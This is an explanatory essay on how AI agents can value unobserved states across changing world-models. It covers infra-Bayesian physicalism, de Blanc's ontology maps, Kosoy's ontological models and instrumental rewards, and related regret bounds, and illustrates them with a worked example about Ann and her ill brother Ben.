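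The drawback is that the agent cannot value anything about physics except the computations the universe carries out. Filan asked Kosoy about someone who wants there to be chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. She answered that a physicalist agent can't have this preference, at least in the sense he meant, because its loss depends on which programs are running and what they output, not on what the universe is ultimately made of.

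### A selfish agent

The simplest case is an agent that cares only about its own experiences. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants the universe to run its source code on the experience of taking a nice bath and eating tasty food.

A *destiny* is a history of actions and observations that lasts until a fixed final time. A selfish cartesian agent already has a loss L(*d*) for every destiny *d*, and Kosoy and Appel convert it into a loss on elΓ. They count a history as experienced if the world runs the agent's program on it and on every earlier stage of it. In terms of α, this means that all the computational universes in α agree about what the agent does at each stage. If *X* is the set of experienced histories, the loss is

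L_phys(*y*, α) = min_{*h* ∈ *X*} max_{*d* continues *h*} L(*d*).

For each experienced history, the formula finds the worst destiny that could still follow. It then takes the history whose worst destiny is least bad.

Suppose an agent lives for at most two evenings, has either a hot bath or a cold one on each, and has a loss equal to the number of cold baths. If the world runs its program on two hot baths, the full history has a loss of 0. The first evening alone is also an experienced history, and its worst continuation has a loss of 1, but the minimum is still 0. A complete life therefore gets the same loss as it would from a cartesian agent.

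If the agent dies after one hot bath, the only experienced histories are the first evening and the moment before it. The loss is 1, the same as if the agent had lived to have a cold bath, so death counts as the worst future that was still possible.

If the world runs the program on two hot baths in one place and two cold baths in another, the loss is 0. The two histories belong to different copies of the agent, and the better-off copy determines the loss.

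A selfish loss function has to refer to the agent's own source code, so Kosoy and Appel let L take the code as an extra input. Two agents with the same selfish formula, such as "maximize my own happiness", want different things because the formula refers to a different program for each agent, unlike "maximize Ben's happiness", which refers to the same program for everyone.

### States that nobody observes

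Ann's wish for Ben to recover is not selfish. Kosoy told Filan that a less selfish agent could care about programs that represent other people, or about a single program that represents a whole society and its interactions. The 2021 paper gives a general recipe for such cases, with a set of hidden states, a set of possible moves for nature, and a program T that takes the current state, the agent's action and nature's move and outputs the next state. A separate rule determines what the agent observes in each state. The agent's original loss function applies to complete sequences of all of these, including the hidden states.

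In Ann's case, the hidden state could record whether Ben is well and whether anyone has bribed the clinic. Her actions are to pay for a doctor or to bribe the clinic, and nature's move determines whether treatment works. She observes a cheerful letter if Ben is well or the clinic has taken a bribe. Her loss is 1 if Ben is ill at the end and 0 if he is well.

A history of hidden states counts as real if it meets three conditions. Ann must experience the visible part of it. Her observations must be the ones the rule assigns to the hidden states. And the world must run T at every step, so that all the computational universes in α agree on each next state. The loss has the same form as before. It takes the worst continuation of each real history, and then the history whose worst continuation is least bad. Bribing the clinic changes the letters but doesn't help Ben, so it doesn't lower Ann's loss.

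Kosoy and Appel treat T as part of the definition of the hidden state rather than as a theory about how illness works. Ann uses T to specify what she means by Ben being ill and getting better, and the bridge transform then determines whether anything in the world behaves that way. Nature's moves don't need a separate record, because they are the moves that appear in the inputs on which the world runs T.

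In another version, T does not take Ann's action as input. She can still influence Ben's health, because her hypothesis may connect the output of her program with the inputs on which the world runs T. If her hypothesis links paying for a doctor to runs of T in which the illness responds, she has a reason to pay.

Ann could not satisfy this loss function just by imagining Ben's recovery. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that people can know something about a program's output without the world running the program in full. For example, someone who hates getting wet can tell that he would dislike being kissed in a thunderstorm, but only the full computation would settle exactly how his brain would react. Similarly, a daydream about Ben's recovery leaves most of the details open, though a simulation that fixed all of them would count as a real recovery.

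### Gliders and a single cell

Kosoy and Appel also construct a loss function for an agent that cares about patterns in a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that update together at each step, following a fixed rule about their neighbours. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is on or off and a five-cell pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. An agent might want as many gliders as possible to exist, whether or not it ever sees one.

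In the Game of Life, the state of a cell after one step depends on the 3×3 block of cells centered on it, and its state after two steps depends on the 5×5 block. For every number of steps, there is a program that takes the starting block and outputs the later state of the middle cell. A partial history covers a finite set of cells at particular times, along with all the earlier cells that affect them. It counts as real if the world runs the programs that lead from its earlier cells to its later ones.

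The loss is again the minimum, over real partial histories, of the maximum loss over the complete histories that contain each one. These complete histories can break the automaton's rule outside the part the world has computed. An agent that wants gliders therefore assumes there are none in the rest of the grid.

The smallest interesting automaton has a single cell that flips at every step, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Suppose the loss is 0 if the cell is 1 at time 1, and 1 otherwise. There are two programs to consider, the update on input 0 and the update on input 1. If we write their outputs side by side in that order, the correct computational universe is 10. The world can run either update, both or neither:

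| Update run on | α | Computed histories | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 only | {10, 11} | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| Both inputs | {10} | 0 → 1 and 1 → 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 only | {10, 00} | 1 → 0 | 1 |
| Neither | {00, 01, 10, 11} | none | 1 |

In the first row, the history 0 → 1 is real, and nothing that happens later can change the cell's state at time 1. In the last row, no real history reaches time 1, so the worst continuation has the cell at 0.

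The first two rows have the same loss even though the world also runs the bad history in the second, so the agent ignores the bad history whenever the good one runs too. The last two rows also have the same loss, so running only the bad history is no worse than running nothing, as the original theory requires.

Kosoy and Appel call their definition of the selfish loss, which takes a minimum, somewhat arbitrary. Kosoy told a reader that an agent could instead add up values for the programs that the world runs. She preferred the minimum because it seemed less extreme, but said that agents can have any loss function that respects the monotonicity principle. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, in a footnote, attributes the original work's restriction to agents that care only about their best-off copy to this principle. That seems too strong, because an agent that got some benefit from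 every additional good life would also respect the principle. The principle does exclude an agent that goes by the average of its copies, since adding a badly-off copy would then make things worse.

### Diamonds

The agent that wants as much diamond as possible needs a theory of physics in which diamond is defined. Kosoy and Appel suggest either classical physics, with diamond defined by its physical and chemical properties, or the quantum mechanics of slow-moving particles, with diamond defined by its molecular structure. The two definitions may agree in our universe but disagree in others, as with Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where a substance with a different chemical formula looks and tastes like water. They think neither definition is the right one, and the agent's designer has to choose. The designer would also have to choose whether carbon-14 counts.

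A theory of physics is much like a cellular automaton, since it determines how one state of the world leads to the next. Kosoy and Appel therefore expect the same construction to work for physics. A history containing diamonds is real if the world runs the program that simulates it from its starting conditions. Where the theory is incomplete, Knightian uncertainty would fill the gaps. One reader asked for evidence that such rough, incomplete theories can be turned into loss functions. The 2021 paper gives the analogy with cellular automata but no worked example.

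If the construction works, the agent avoids a problem with Arbital's diamond maximizer, which had to explain quantum experiments as the work of a giant classical computer. A physicalist agent can define diamond in classical terms and still believe in quantum mechanics. It uses the classical theory only to check whether a world of quantum fields runs the classical program, not to make predictions. A person could similarly check whether a calculator made of unfamiliar parts is multiplying.

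However, this agent would also be satisfied with simulated diamonds. Kosoy accepts this, and told Filan that a physicalist that wants paperclips wants the universe to run computations that simulate a world with a lot of paperclips. Because of the minimum, if a computer simulated a world with more diamond than ours, the simulation would determine the agent's loss, and the agent would have no reason to make real diamonds unless it could make more than the simulation contained. If the agent's theory of physics is coarse enough, a planet-sized diamond may take far fewer resources to simulate than to make. Pictures of diamonds still wouldn't satisfy the agent, because a picture does not run the physics.

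Kosoy and Appel think human preferences could be handled much as diamonds are, with a "theory of people" in place of the theory of physics.

### How the agent scores a policy

A policy specifies what the agent would do after every possible history. To score a policy π, the agent starts with Br(ζ⋉Θ), the mixture of its transformed hypotheses weighted by the prior. It then keeps only the contributions that put all their weight on pairs (*y*, α) consistent with following π. Finally, it takes the highest expected loss among the contributions that remain. In symbols,

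L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ⋉Θ) ∩ ⊤_{C^π})(L),

where C^π is the set of pairs consistent with π, and ⊤_{C^π} is the set of all contributions that give no weight to anything outside C^π. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest score. As in ordinary infra-Bayesianism, the score is the average of the worst cases under the different hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

The one-cell automaton is too simple to illustrate this. An agent that knows the cell flips already knows both outputs, so both updates count as running whatever the agent does. Ann, however, does not know exactly what Ben would do with a day of good health. Suppose her loss is 0 if the world runs the program that determines how he would spend that day, and 1 if it doesn't.

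She gives a weight of 0.75 to the hypothesis that the doctor is competent. In that case, Ben's chance of recovery is between 0.6 and 0.8 with treatment and between 0.3 and 0.5 without it. She gives the remaining 0.25 to the hypothesis that the doctor is a fraud, in which case the chance is between 0.3 and 0.5 either way. If she pays for the doctor, the worst-case loss is 0.4 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second, so the score is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475. If she bribes the clinic, the score is 0.7, so she pays for the doctor to get the lower expected loss.

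The calculation depends on Ann being unable to predict Ben's healthy day in every detail. If she could, the program would count as running even if he never recovered, and the doctor would make no difference to her loss.

### Which memories the agent answers for

The remaining step is to define when a pair (*y*, α) is consistent with a policy. Kosoy and Appel reject the naive condition, which requires the agent's program in *y* to do what the policy prescribes on every possible history, including those that never happen. Their objection is that someone could run the program with false memories.

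Suppose Ann remembers thirty letters from the clinic that all turned out to be honest. Somebody else could run a copy of her program with the same memories, even though the copy never received any letters. Under the naive rule, the copy does whatever Ann decides to do given those memories, and she has to consider the consequences of both their actions. She can't tell which of the two she is, so she can't treat the letters as evidence that the clinic is honest. Kosoy explained to Filan that an agent that can't rely on its memories can never learn anything with certainty, and nobody could prove that it learns to act well.

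They adopt a rule they call *fair*, which requires the policy to match what the program does only on histories that the agent really experienced. For a history to count, the world must have run the program at every earlier stage, and the actions in the program's memory must be the ones it chose at those stages. Ann therefore takes no responsibility for the copy with the forged letters and treats its behaviour as part of the world that she doesn't control.

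The agent can also run other programs on a computer, and a faulty computer would undermine learning just as a false memory would. The fair rule therefore excludes any history in which the computer has given a wrong answer.

Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain of experience. Kosoy replied that continuity depends on the sequence of observations and actions. If the sequence resumes where it left off, the agent's history is continuous, however long the gap.

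Kosoy and Appel described the fair rule as tentative. They had proved only one result in its favour: the pairs consistent with a policy do not depend on what the policy prescribes after actions it would never have taken. The rule was meant mainly to make learning possible, but they had not yet proved any guarantees about learning.

### Theories that involve chance

Kosoy and Appel did not know how to define the loss when the agent's values refer to a probabilistic theory of physics. The program T outputs a single next state for each input, but such a theory gives only probabilities for the next state. One could treat the random events as moves by nature, but then the agent would have to assume the worst possible outcome wherever the computation stopped, instead of averaging over the possible outcomes.

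The closest later work is *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which studies a selfish agent that records its observations of a quantum system on a memory tape. The agent's hypothesis assigns the usual quantum probabilities to the results of each possible measurement but does not specify how the results of different measurements are correlated. The bridge transform then determines which observation histories the world runs the agent on.

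The results differ from those of the textbook, or Copenhagen, interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each measurement has one outcome. Here, the world may run copies of the agent that have seen different outcomes, and the loss depends on the best-off copy. The agent's expected loss can therefore be lower than under the Copenhagen interpretation, even for a single measurement with two possible outcomes. The difference matters less in the long run. If losses add up over many steps and the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the lowest total losses it can achieve under the two interpretations differ by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. These results hold under both the naive and fair rules.

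This doesn't solve the problem that Kosoy and Appel left open. The probabilities belong to the agent's beliefs about the world, and its loss still depends only on what it observes. An agent that defined diamond in terms of a theory involving chance would still have no loss function. The same work also lists, as a limitation of the whole framework, the difficulty of translating loss functions stated in more traditional terms into ones about computations.

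## How do learning-theoretic accounts carry values from one world-model to another?

A physicalist agent never has to translate its values between world-models, because it defines them on computations. In 2011, de Blanc tried the more direct approach of attaching values to the states of one world-model and looking for a mechanical way to translate them to another. Kosoy has since proposed two accounts based on learning theory, which studies how well an agent can do when it has to find out what sort of world it is in.

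### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the old state. The new state determines the probability of each observation. A model with *n* states consists of an *n*×*n* table of transition probabilities, T^x, for each action *x*, and a table *A* with the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps the same actions and observations when it changes models.

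Suppose an agent's utility function *U* is defined on the states of its old model, O_0, and the agent now believes a new model, O_1. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability, written *U*∘φ. For example, if a new state maps with equal probability to an old state with utility 1 and another with utility 0, its utility is 0.5.

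Many maps are possible, so he needs a way to choose one. The choice shouldn't depend on the names of the states. If the two models differ only in those names, φ should match their states exactly, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. He therefore also looks for a map back, which he calls φ^(−1) although it may not be a true inverse, and chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other. To simulate an action in the new model, he translates the new state into the old model, applies the old transition table, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should lead to similar observations.

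He measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero if Q matches P and grows as Q gives low probability to things that P makes likely. The best pair of maps minimizes

Σ_x D(T_1^x ‖ φ^(−1) T_0^x φ) + D(A_1 ‖ A_0 φ) + Σ_x D(T_0^x ‖ φ T_1^x φ^(−1)) + D(A_0 ‖ A_1 φ^(−1)).

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms, which makes the tables the wrong size. The version above follows his description in words.)

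De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Because his simple search often got stuck on inferior maps, de Blanc ran it from ten random starting points and kept the best result. That map matches the ends of the new corridor to the old ends, and the squares next to them to the old inner squares. The middle square maps to each of the old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The agent's utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

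The result is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square of the four, the same map would give the second square of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, but nothing in the old goal implies that the middle square is half as good as the one the agent wanted. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but his own figures contradict this for the middle square, which comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours.

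He offered the method to start a discussion. It becomes infeasible for large models and doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors or starts to measure time in different steps. His requirement that names shouldn't matter creates another limit. Suppose that in Ann's old model Ben is well or ill with equal probability each week, whatever she does, and the letters are the same either way. The two states play the same role in the model, so a map that swaps them scores exactly as well as one that doesn't, and the translation could leave her wanting Ben to be ill.

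### One loose model that every hypothesis refines

De Blanc suggested that a programmer could write a utility function for one understandable model and translate it into every other model before switching the agent on. Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's post on the pointers problem, makes the translation part of each hypothesis, so the agent doesn't have to search for one when it adopts a different world-model.

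She starts with the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set *S* of states, a starting state s_0, a set *A* of actions, a set *O* of observations and a transition rule *T*. For each state and action, *T* gives the probability of every combination of next state and observation. A reward function assigns each state a number. The agent sees the observations but not the states. In an *infra-POMDP*, the transition rule is underspecified, so it gives a closed convex set of probability distributions for each state and action.

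The *ontological model* is an infra-POMDP with states S_ont, a starting state, a transition rule T_ont and a reward function r: S_ont → ℝ. In Ann's case it could have two states, "ill" and "well", with rewards of 0 and 1. Ben starts ill. In any week when he is ill, his chance of being well the next week is between 0.3 and 0.9 if Ann pays for a doctor, and between 0.1 and 0.5 if she doesn't. Once he is well, he stays well. Any letter may arrive at any time.

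Each hypothesis is a more detailed model with its own states *S*, its own transition rule *T*, and an *interpretation map* ι: S → S_ont. One hypothesis might keep track of the bacteria in Ben's lungs, his immune response and the clinic's finances. Its map ι throws all this away except for whether Ben is well. The map must take the starting state to the starting state, and it must respect the transitions. This means that if Ann takes a hypothesis's prediction for a state *s* and an action *a*, and replaces every next state with its interpretation, the result must be something the ontological model allows:

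(ι × id)_* T(s, a) ⊆ T_ont(ι(s), a).

Kosoy does not write this condition out. It has to be an inclusion rather than an equation, because she allows a hypothesis to be an ordinary POMDP, which makes one definite prediction where the ontological model has a range. A hypothesis that the doctor cures Ben with probability 0.7 each week satisfies the condition, but one that puts the probability at 0.2 does not, so Ann can never come to believe it.

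The reward in a detailed state *s* is r(ι(*s*)), or r∘ι for short. Ann's reward is still 1 when Ben is well and 0 when he is ill, even if she changes her mind about bacteria or what they are made of. Given a prior over the hypotheses and a discount rate, she can act as an infra-Bayesian agent, or as an ordinary Bayesian one if every hypothesis is a POMDP.

The ontological model has to allow more than one distribution for each state and action, or the agent would have nothing useful to learn. If T_ont gave only one, every hypothesis would have to reproduce its probabilities exactly, so all of them would agree about how likely each letter was and how each of Ann's actions affected Ben. They could differ only on matters that made no difference to either. Kosoy adds that it may also be desirable for the model not to be dogmatic about what the agent will observe, which is why Ann's model allows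 any letter.

T_ont can also be too loose. If it allowed every transition, almost any way of sorting detailed states into two groups would qualify as an interpretation. Under one hypothesis, Ben could count as "well" whenever the clinic's roof was red. The model would then do little to constrain the meaning of "well", and ruling out such hypotheses would depend on the prior giving them a low weight. Kosoy offers no rule for how loose to make the model, and I doubt that the mathematics alone could supply one.

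If a person has a prior over many such hypotheses, as Kosoy proposes, she can value things that exist only in a mistaken one. For example, she may want her dead ancestors to be pleased with her. Her ontological model might have states for "pleased", "displeased" and "no ancestors watching". On a hypothesis without ghosts, ι maps every state to "no ancestors watching". Her reward function already assigns a value to that state, so her values don't depend on the ghost hypothesis being true.

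This removes the puzzle only if the ontological model can represent the truth, because Kosoy's agent can't revise that model and fits whatever it learns into it. If every state in a person's model included ancestors, that person would have to interpret every possible world as containing ancestors, just as Arbital's diamond maximizer would have to interpret every world as containing classical atoms.

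### When no evidence can separate two hypotheses

Suppose Ann can send money to one of two clinics, North or South, each week. On one hypothesis, North uses the money to keep Ben well for the week, while South steals it and leaves him ill. On the other, the roles are reversed. The clinics send identical receipts, and Ann hears nothing else. Her ontological model allows both hypotheses.

If she gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.6, sending the money to North is worth 0.6 a week and sending it to South is worth 0.4. The receipts are equally likely on both hypotheses, so Bayes's rule never changes the weights, however many she collects, and her choice comes entirely from her prior. She will pay North for the rest of her life, and if South was the honest clinic, Ben will be ill throughout. If she instead put both hypotheses, unweighted, into a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis, always paying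 the same clinic would have a worst case of no healthy weeks. Alternating between the clinics would guarantee about half, so she would alternate.

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives an abstract version of this case and uses it to show a problem with *Bayesian regret*, learning theory's usual measure of success. Bayesian regret is the gap between the total reward an agent can expect and the total it would get if it knew the true hypothesis from the start, averaged over the prior. Suppose the two hypotheses have equal weight, the starting week is worth 0.5, and each week counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. Whatever Ann does, she can expect a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would get 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. Ann's regret is therefore 4.5, and she can't reduce it by learning.

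The workaround of scoring each history by its average utility hides this regret, because the better-informed agent's total then falls to 5 as well.

### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

Kosoy says the failure occurs because no experiment could reveal the hidden reward. She compares such a reward to valuing the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence would make no observable difference. She proposes attaching rewards to *instrumental states* instead. An instrumental state specifies how likely every future observation would be under each course of action the agent might take. Two hidden states that agree on all these probabilities count as the same state and get the same reward.

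A reward function of this kind applies in every ontology without translation, because one can work out the observable consequences of each state in any POMDP and look up the reward. Kosoy requires the function to be continuous, which roughly means that differences in the very distant future barely affect the reward. It must also be affine, so that the reward for a mixture of two instrumental states is the weighted average of their rewards. The agent cannot distinguish such a mixture from a lottery between the two states, so it should value the mixture and the lottery equally.

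Her first theorem is that these are exactly the rewards an agent can estimate by experiment. For every such reward function, there is a procedure that is certain to end, and a rule for scoring its results, such that the average score equals the reward for the world's state when the procedure began. Conversely, any such procedure with bounded scores defines a reward function of this kind.

The experiment may harm what the agent values. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maker outside a closed box, using levers to work mechanical arms inside it. The agent can get some idea of what is happening from the sounds. Opening a shutter gives a clear view of the metal but sends the arms into chaotic motion, which ruins whatever they have made. To have paperclips, the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and leave them unseen. Ann may be in a similar position if the only way to check on Ben is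 an exhausting visit that would set back his recovery.

Her second theorem, a regret bound, needs stronger assumptions. The agent sees the full state of the world as a label but doesn't know what the label means for its reward. In her example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it needs an experiment to find out which metal is heavier. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the experiment has a bounded average length, and that there are no traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from.

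Under these conditions, some policy's average regret per step goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. With a discount factor of γ, the regret is at most proportional to the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)). The corresponding bound for visible rewards has a square root instead. If we ignore the logarithm, making the agent's time horizon a thousand times longer divides the first bound by 10 and the second by about 32. The policy in the proof draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, runs the reward experiment, and then draws again. Kosoy left for later work the case where the agent doesn't see the full state.

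Researchers in mainstream reinforcement learning also study rewards that an agent can't always see. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent that may need to ask a human for its reward. Learning algorithms often explore optimistically, trying whatever might turn out to be very good. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, warn that if some rewards are unobservable, an optimistic agent can settle into poor behaviour without exploring enough to resolve its uncertainty. Ann, for example, could keep paying a clinic because it might be the honest one, without ever learning from the payments whether it was.

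Instrumental rewards exclude some things that people care about. An agent can't do experiments after its death, so if it then receives the same blank observation forever, every possible state of the world after its death counts as the same instrumental state, with one fixed reward. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. It should do so because the person will live, but its reward can't depend on whether the person survives. She notes that a theory without learning guarantees can allow wholly unobservable rewards and handle this case easily. The ontological model in her later review allows such rewards, and she lists as an open question what guarantees to expect when the agent can't tell some of its hypotheses apart.

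### General utilities for AIXI

A utility function over whole histories of actions and observations also remains defined however the agent's model of physics changes. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen (2012) sought an alternative to AIXI's sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter's more general theory establishes when an agent that values histories has a best policy, but it still doesn't apply utilities to hidden states.

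The condition is that the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of a history almost determines its utility. Without this, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might be rewarded only the first time it presses a button, with a reward of 1 − 1/*t* if that happens at step *t*. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

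The value of a policy can also depend on how the agent interprets the probability lost when some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions. If the agent treats the lost probability as a chance of death, someone has to assign utilities to histories that end. If the agent treats it as ignorance, the agent can assume the worst continuation. For an ordinary sum of discounted rewards, both interpretations give the same value if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the agent then receives no further reward in either case.

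The death reading and the ignorance reading rank policies differently in one of the paper's examples. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2^(−*t*), so always playing safe has a value of 1. On the death reading, always taking the risk has a value of only 2/3. But the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so on the ignorance reading even the worst continuation after the interaction ends gives 1 at every step. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, which ranks the risky policy above the safe one.

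Assuming the worst also makes the agent's value easier to compute, in a limited sense. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, another can approximate the value of the best policy from below, though neither program necessarily gives a bound on its error. This can fail when the missing probability is treated as the chance of death and some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Wyeth's summary, *AIXI with general utility functions*, describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

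### An AI that shares a person's prior

Wentworth's original question was about two parties, a person and an AI with a better model of the world. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Demski argued against having the AI combine the person's utility function with its own beliefs. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't, the AI can make plans that she has good reason to distrust, even if it has her utility function exactly right. If she does trust the method by which the AI reached its beliefs, an AI that started from her prior would trust it too. On this argument, using her prior has no drawback and protects her from beliefs she would reject.

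One objection is that people's actual beliefs contain many errors. Demski replied that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from any prior one could extract from their brains or behaviour.

Kosoy accepts that the AI should share the person's prior, since running the AI should be rational from that person's point of view. But to infer a person's prior and utility function from her actions, we have to assume that she acts nearly optimally given both. It is then unclear how an AI with the same prior and utility function could do better than she does.

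Kosoy's answer is that the AI can act and observe through different channels from its user's. Suppose Ben needs one of two drugs, and Ann thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first is the one that works. The best she can do is choose the first, with a 0.6 chance of curing him. An AI with the same beliefs and goal, but with access to a blood test that shows which drug works, will cure him for certain. Ann can work this out from her own prior before she switches the AI on, so she has good reason to switch it on.

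Kosoy argues that better thinking can be a special case of having better instruments. She is responding to the objection that this account seems to leave out the better thinking people expect from a clever machine. In what she calls *Turing reinforcement learning*, one of the agent's instruments is a computer it can program. The agent can have hypotheses about the computer's output as well as about the outside world, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

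Suppose a short program predicts how patients respond to a drug but takes a month to run, and an agent treating them has to decide today. A much longer program gives the same answers in a second. Learning the long program from patients alone would take an enormous number of them, because a complicated hypothesis starts with a very low weight. The agent can instead learn the short program from far fewer patients, use its computer in idle hours to learn that the two programs agree, and then use the long one. It gets better at treating patients by reasoning, without seeing more of them. Kosoy called the idea half-baked when she first described it, but it shows how two agents could start with the same beliefs about medicine and end up with very different abilities.

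The AI still can't use Ann's prior as it is, because her hypotheses predict letters, while the AI reads blood tests and the output of programs. To learn anything from a blood test, it needs hypotheses that connect the result to Ben's health, and Ann may have no opinion about that connection. Whoever builds the AI would have to extend her prior to cover the new instruments, and two extensions that make the same predictions about every letter could differ on which drug Ben needs.

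## What does each approach gain, and what does it leave unproved?

On both of Kosoy's accounts, Ann can care about Ben's health without observing it, and can go on caring about it when her picture of physics changes. On the physicalist account, her loss depends on computations. On the other, her reward depends on a loose ontological model, which a map ι connects to each of her hypotheses.

| | Physicalist account | Ontological model |
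|---|---|---|
| Domain of the utility function | Pairs (*y*, α) of program outputs and manifest facts | States of the ontological model |
| Fixed in advance | The programs that define what matters | The model's states and the transitions it allows |
| Bridge rule | None in the hypotheses | The map ι in every hypothesis |
| Two agents share values if | They have equal loss functions on the same programs | They have the same states and rewards, and their maps agree |
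| Results on learning | No regret bound | Regret bounds only for rewards that are visible or that an experiment can reveal |

The fourth row favours the physicalist account. An ontological model specifies how states respond to the agent's actions and what the agent observes. Ben's brother gets phone calls, so his model can't be exactly the same as Ann's, even if it also has the states "ill" and "well" with the same rewards. To find out whether they want the same thing, we would have to check whether their maps count the same situations as "well". For physicalist agents, we only need to compare the loss functions, unless those functions are selfish and refer to each agent's own code.

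### Is the map ι a bridge rule?

Kosoy and Appel rejected a map from physical states to a fixed ontology of values as just another bridge rule. Suppose an agent wants paperclips. Each of its hypotheses describes the world in terms of fields and particles, and includes a map that specifies which arrangements of particles are paperclips. The map might take a thousand bits to write down. In Kosoy and Appel's example, a rival hypothesis uses the same map and adds that if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles. Because the map already defines paperclips, the extra clause might take only ten bits, so the rival would have about a thousandth of the original's weight. The example of the towel over the camera shows the same problem with pixels.

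The map also makes the agent easier to deceive. The agent might consider the hypothesis that a powerful being in another universe is simulating the agent's surroundings and keeping a list of the simulated paperclips. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis needs 500 bits for the laws of physics and 1,000 for the map, while the simulation hypothesis needs 800 bits for the other universe and 100 for a map that reads the list. The simulation hypothesis is 600 bits shorter, so the agent is almost certain that it lives in the simulation. If the agent can also predict what the being wants, it may take an irreversible action to please the being, even though the being doesn't exist.

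The map ι has the same form as the map that Kosoy and Appel rejected, so their objection applies to it unless the prior prevents this, and Kosoy doesn't specify the prior. If a hypothesis's weight depends on the length of its whole description, including ι, Ann must take seriously the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant will double when Ben recovers. If she gives that a thousandth of the weight and thinks the change would kill everyone, she has a reason not to pay for the doctor. The ontological model does little to rule out this hypothesis, because it limits Ben's chances of recovery but doesn't include the fine-structure constant.

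One remedy would be to describe the physics first, without using ι, and give the map a separate weight. A clause about Ben's health would then have to define health in terms of particles, and the whole definition would count toward the hypothesis's complexity. This deals with the doubling constant but not with the simulator, whose hypothesis still gains from having a short map. The agent is also still cartesian, so each hypothesis needs a second bridge rule to turn physical states into letters, and the towel remains a problem.

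The physicalist agent avoids much of this because the program that defines paperclips is part of its loss function, and the length of the loss function doesn't affect the weight of any hypothesis. A hypothesis could still contain the clause "if this program finds that all the paperclips are red, the constant doubles". How many bits the clause adds depends on how hypotheses refer to programs. If the agent considers only 1,024 programs and numbers them, ten bits are enough to pick out any of them, and the clause is again short. The physicalist agent's advantage therefore depends on the choice of a simplicity prior, and Kosoy and Appel left a natural one for physicalist hypotheses to future work. Kosoy has since sketched, but not fully worked out, a version in which a hypothesis can depend on the output of any program but has to include the program's code, so the clause adds as many bits as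 a full definition of paperclips.

The agent must also still do some of what ι did. To determine whether a world of quantum fields runs the program that defines paperclips, it may have to work out how the outputs of a classical simulation depend on those of a quantum one. This is a mathematical question, so it adds nothing to the length of the physical hypothesis, but answering it could take an enormous amount of computing.

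Someone also has to choose the program, and if that program gets a detail of illness wrong, the real world may not run it at all. The agent would then find nothing to care about. An agent with a poor ontological model has the opposite problem, because it has to interpret every world in terms of that model, however badly the model fits.

### Regret bounds for cartesian agents

Kosoy's 2019 theorem about hidden rewards applies to an ordinary Bayesian agent, while the more recent work on infra-Bayesian agents mostly concerns rewards that the agent can see. That work starts from the *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees an outcome each time. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every arm. The outcome can come from a different distribution in the set each time,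 and which one can depend on the agent's past behaviour.

The regret after *T* rounds is

R_T = T·V* − E[Σ_t r_t], where V* = max_x min_P E_P[r].

Here *x* runs over the arms, and *P* over the distributions that the true hypothesis allows for *x*. Suppose Ann donates to one of two clinics every month. North has at least a 0.6 chance of a good report, and South at least 0.3. V* is 0.6, because an agent that knew these minimums could be sure of at least a 0.6 chance by choosing North. If North does better than its minimum, Ann's regret can be negative.

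Kosoy proved that for a large class of these problems, some agent's regret grows only as the square root of *T*. If Ann goes on for 10,000 months instead of 100, the bound on her total regret is ten times higher, but the bound on her regret per month is ten times lower.

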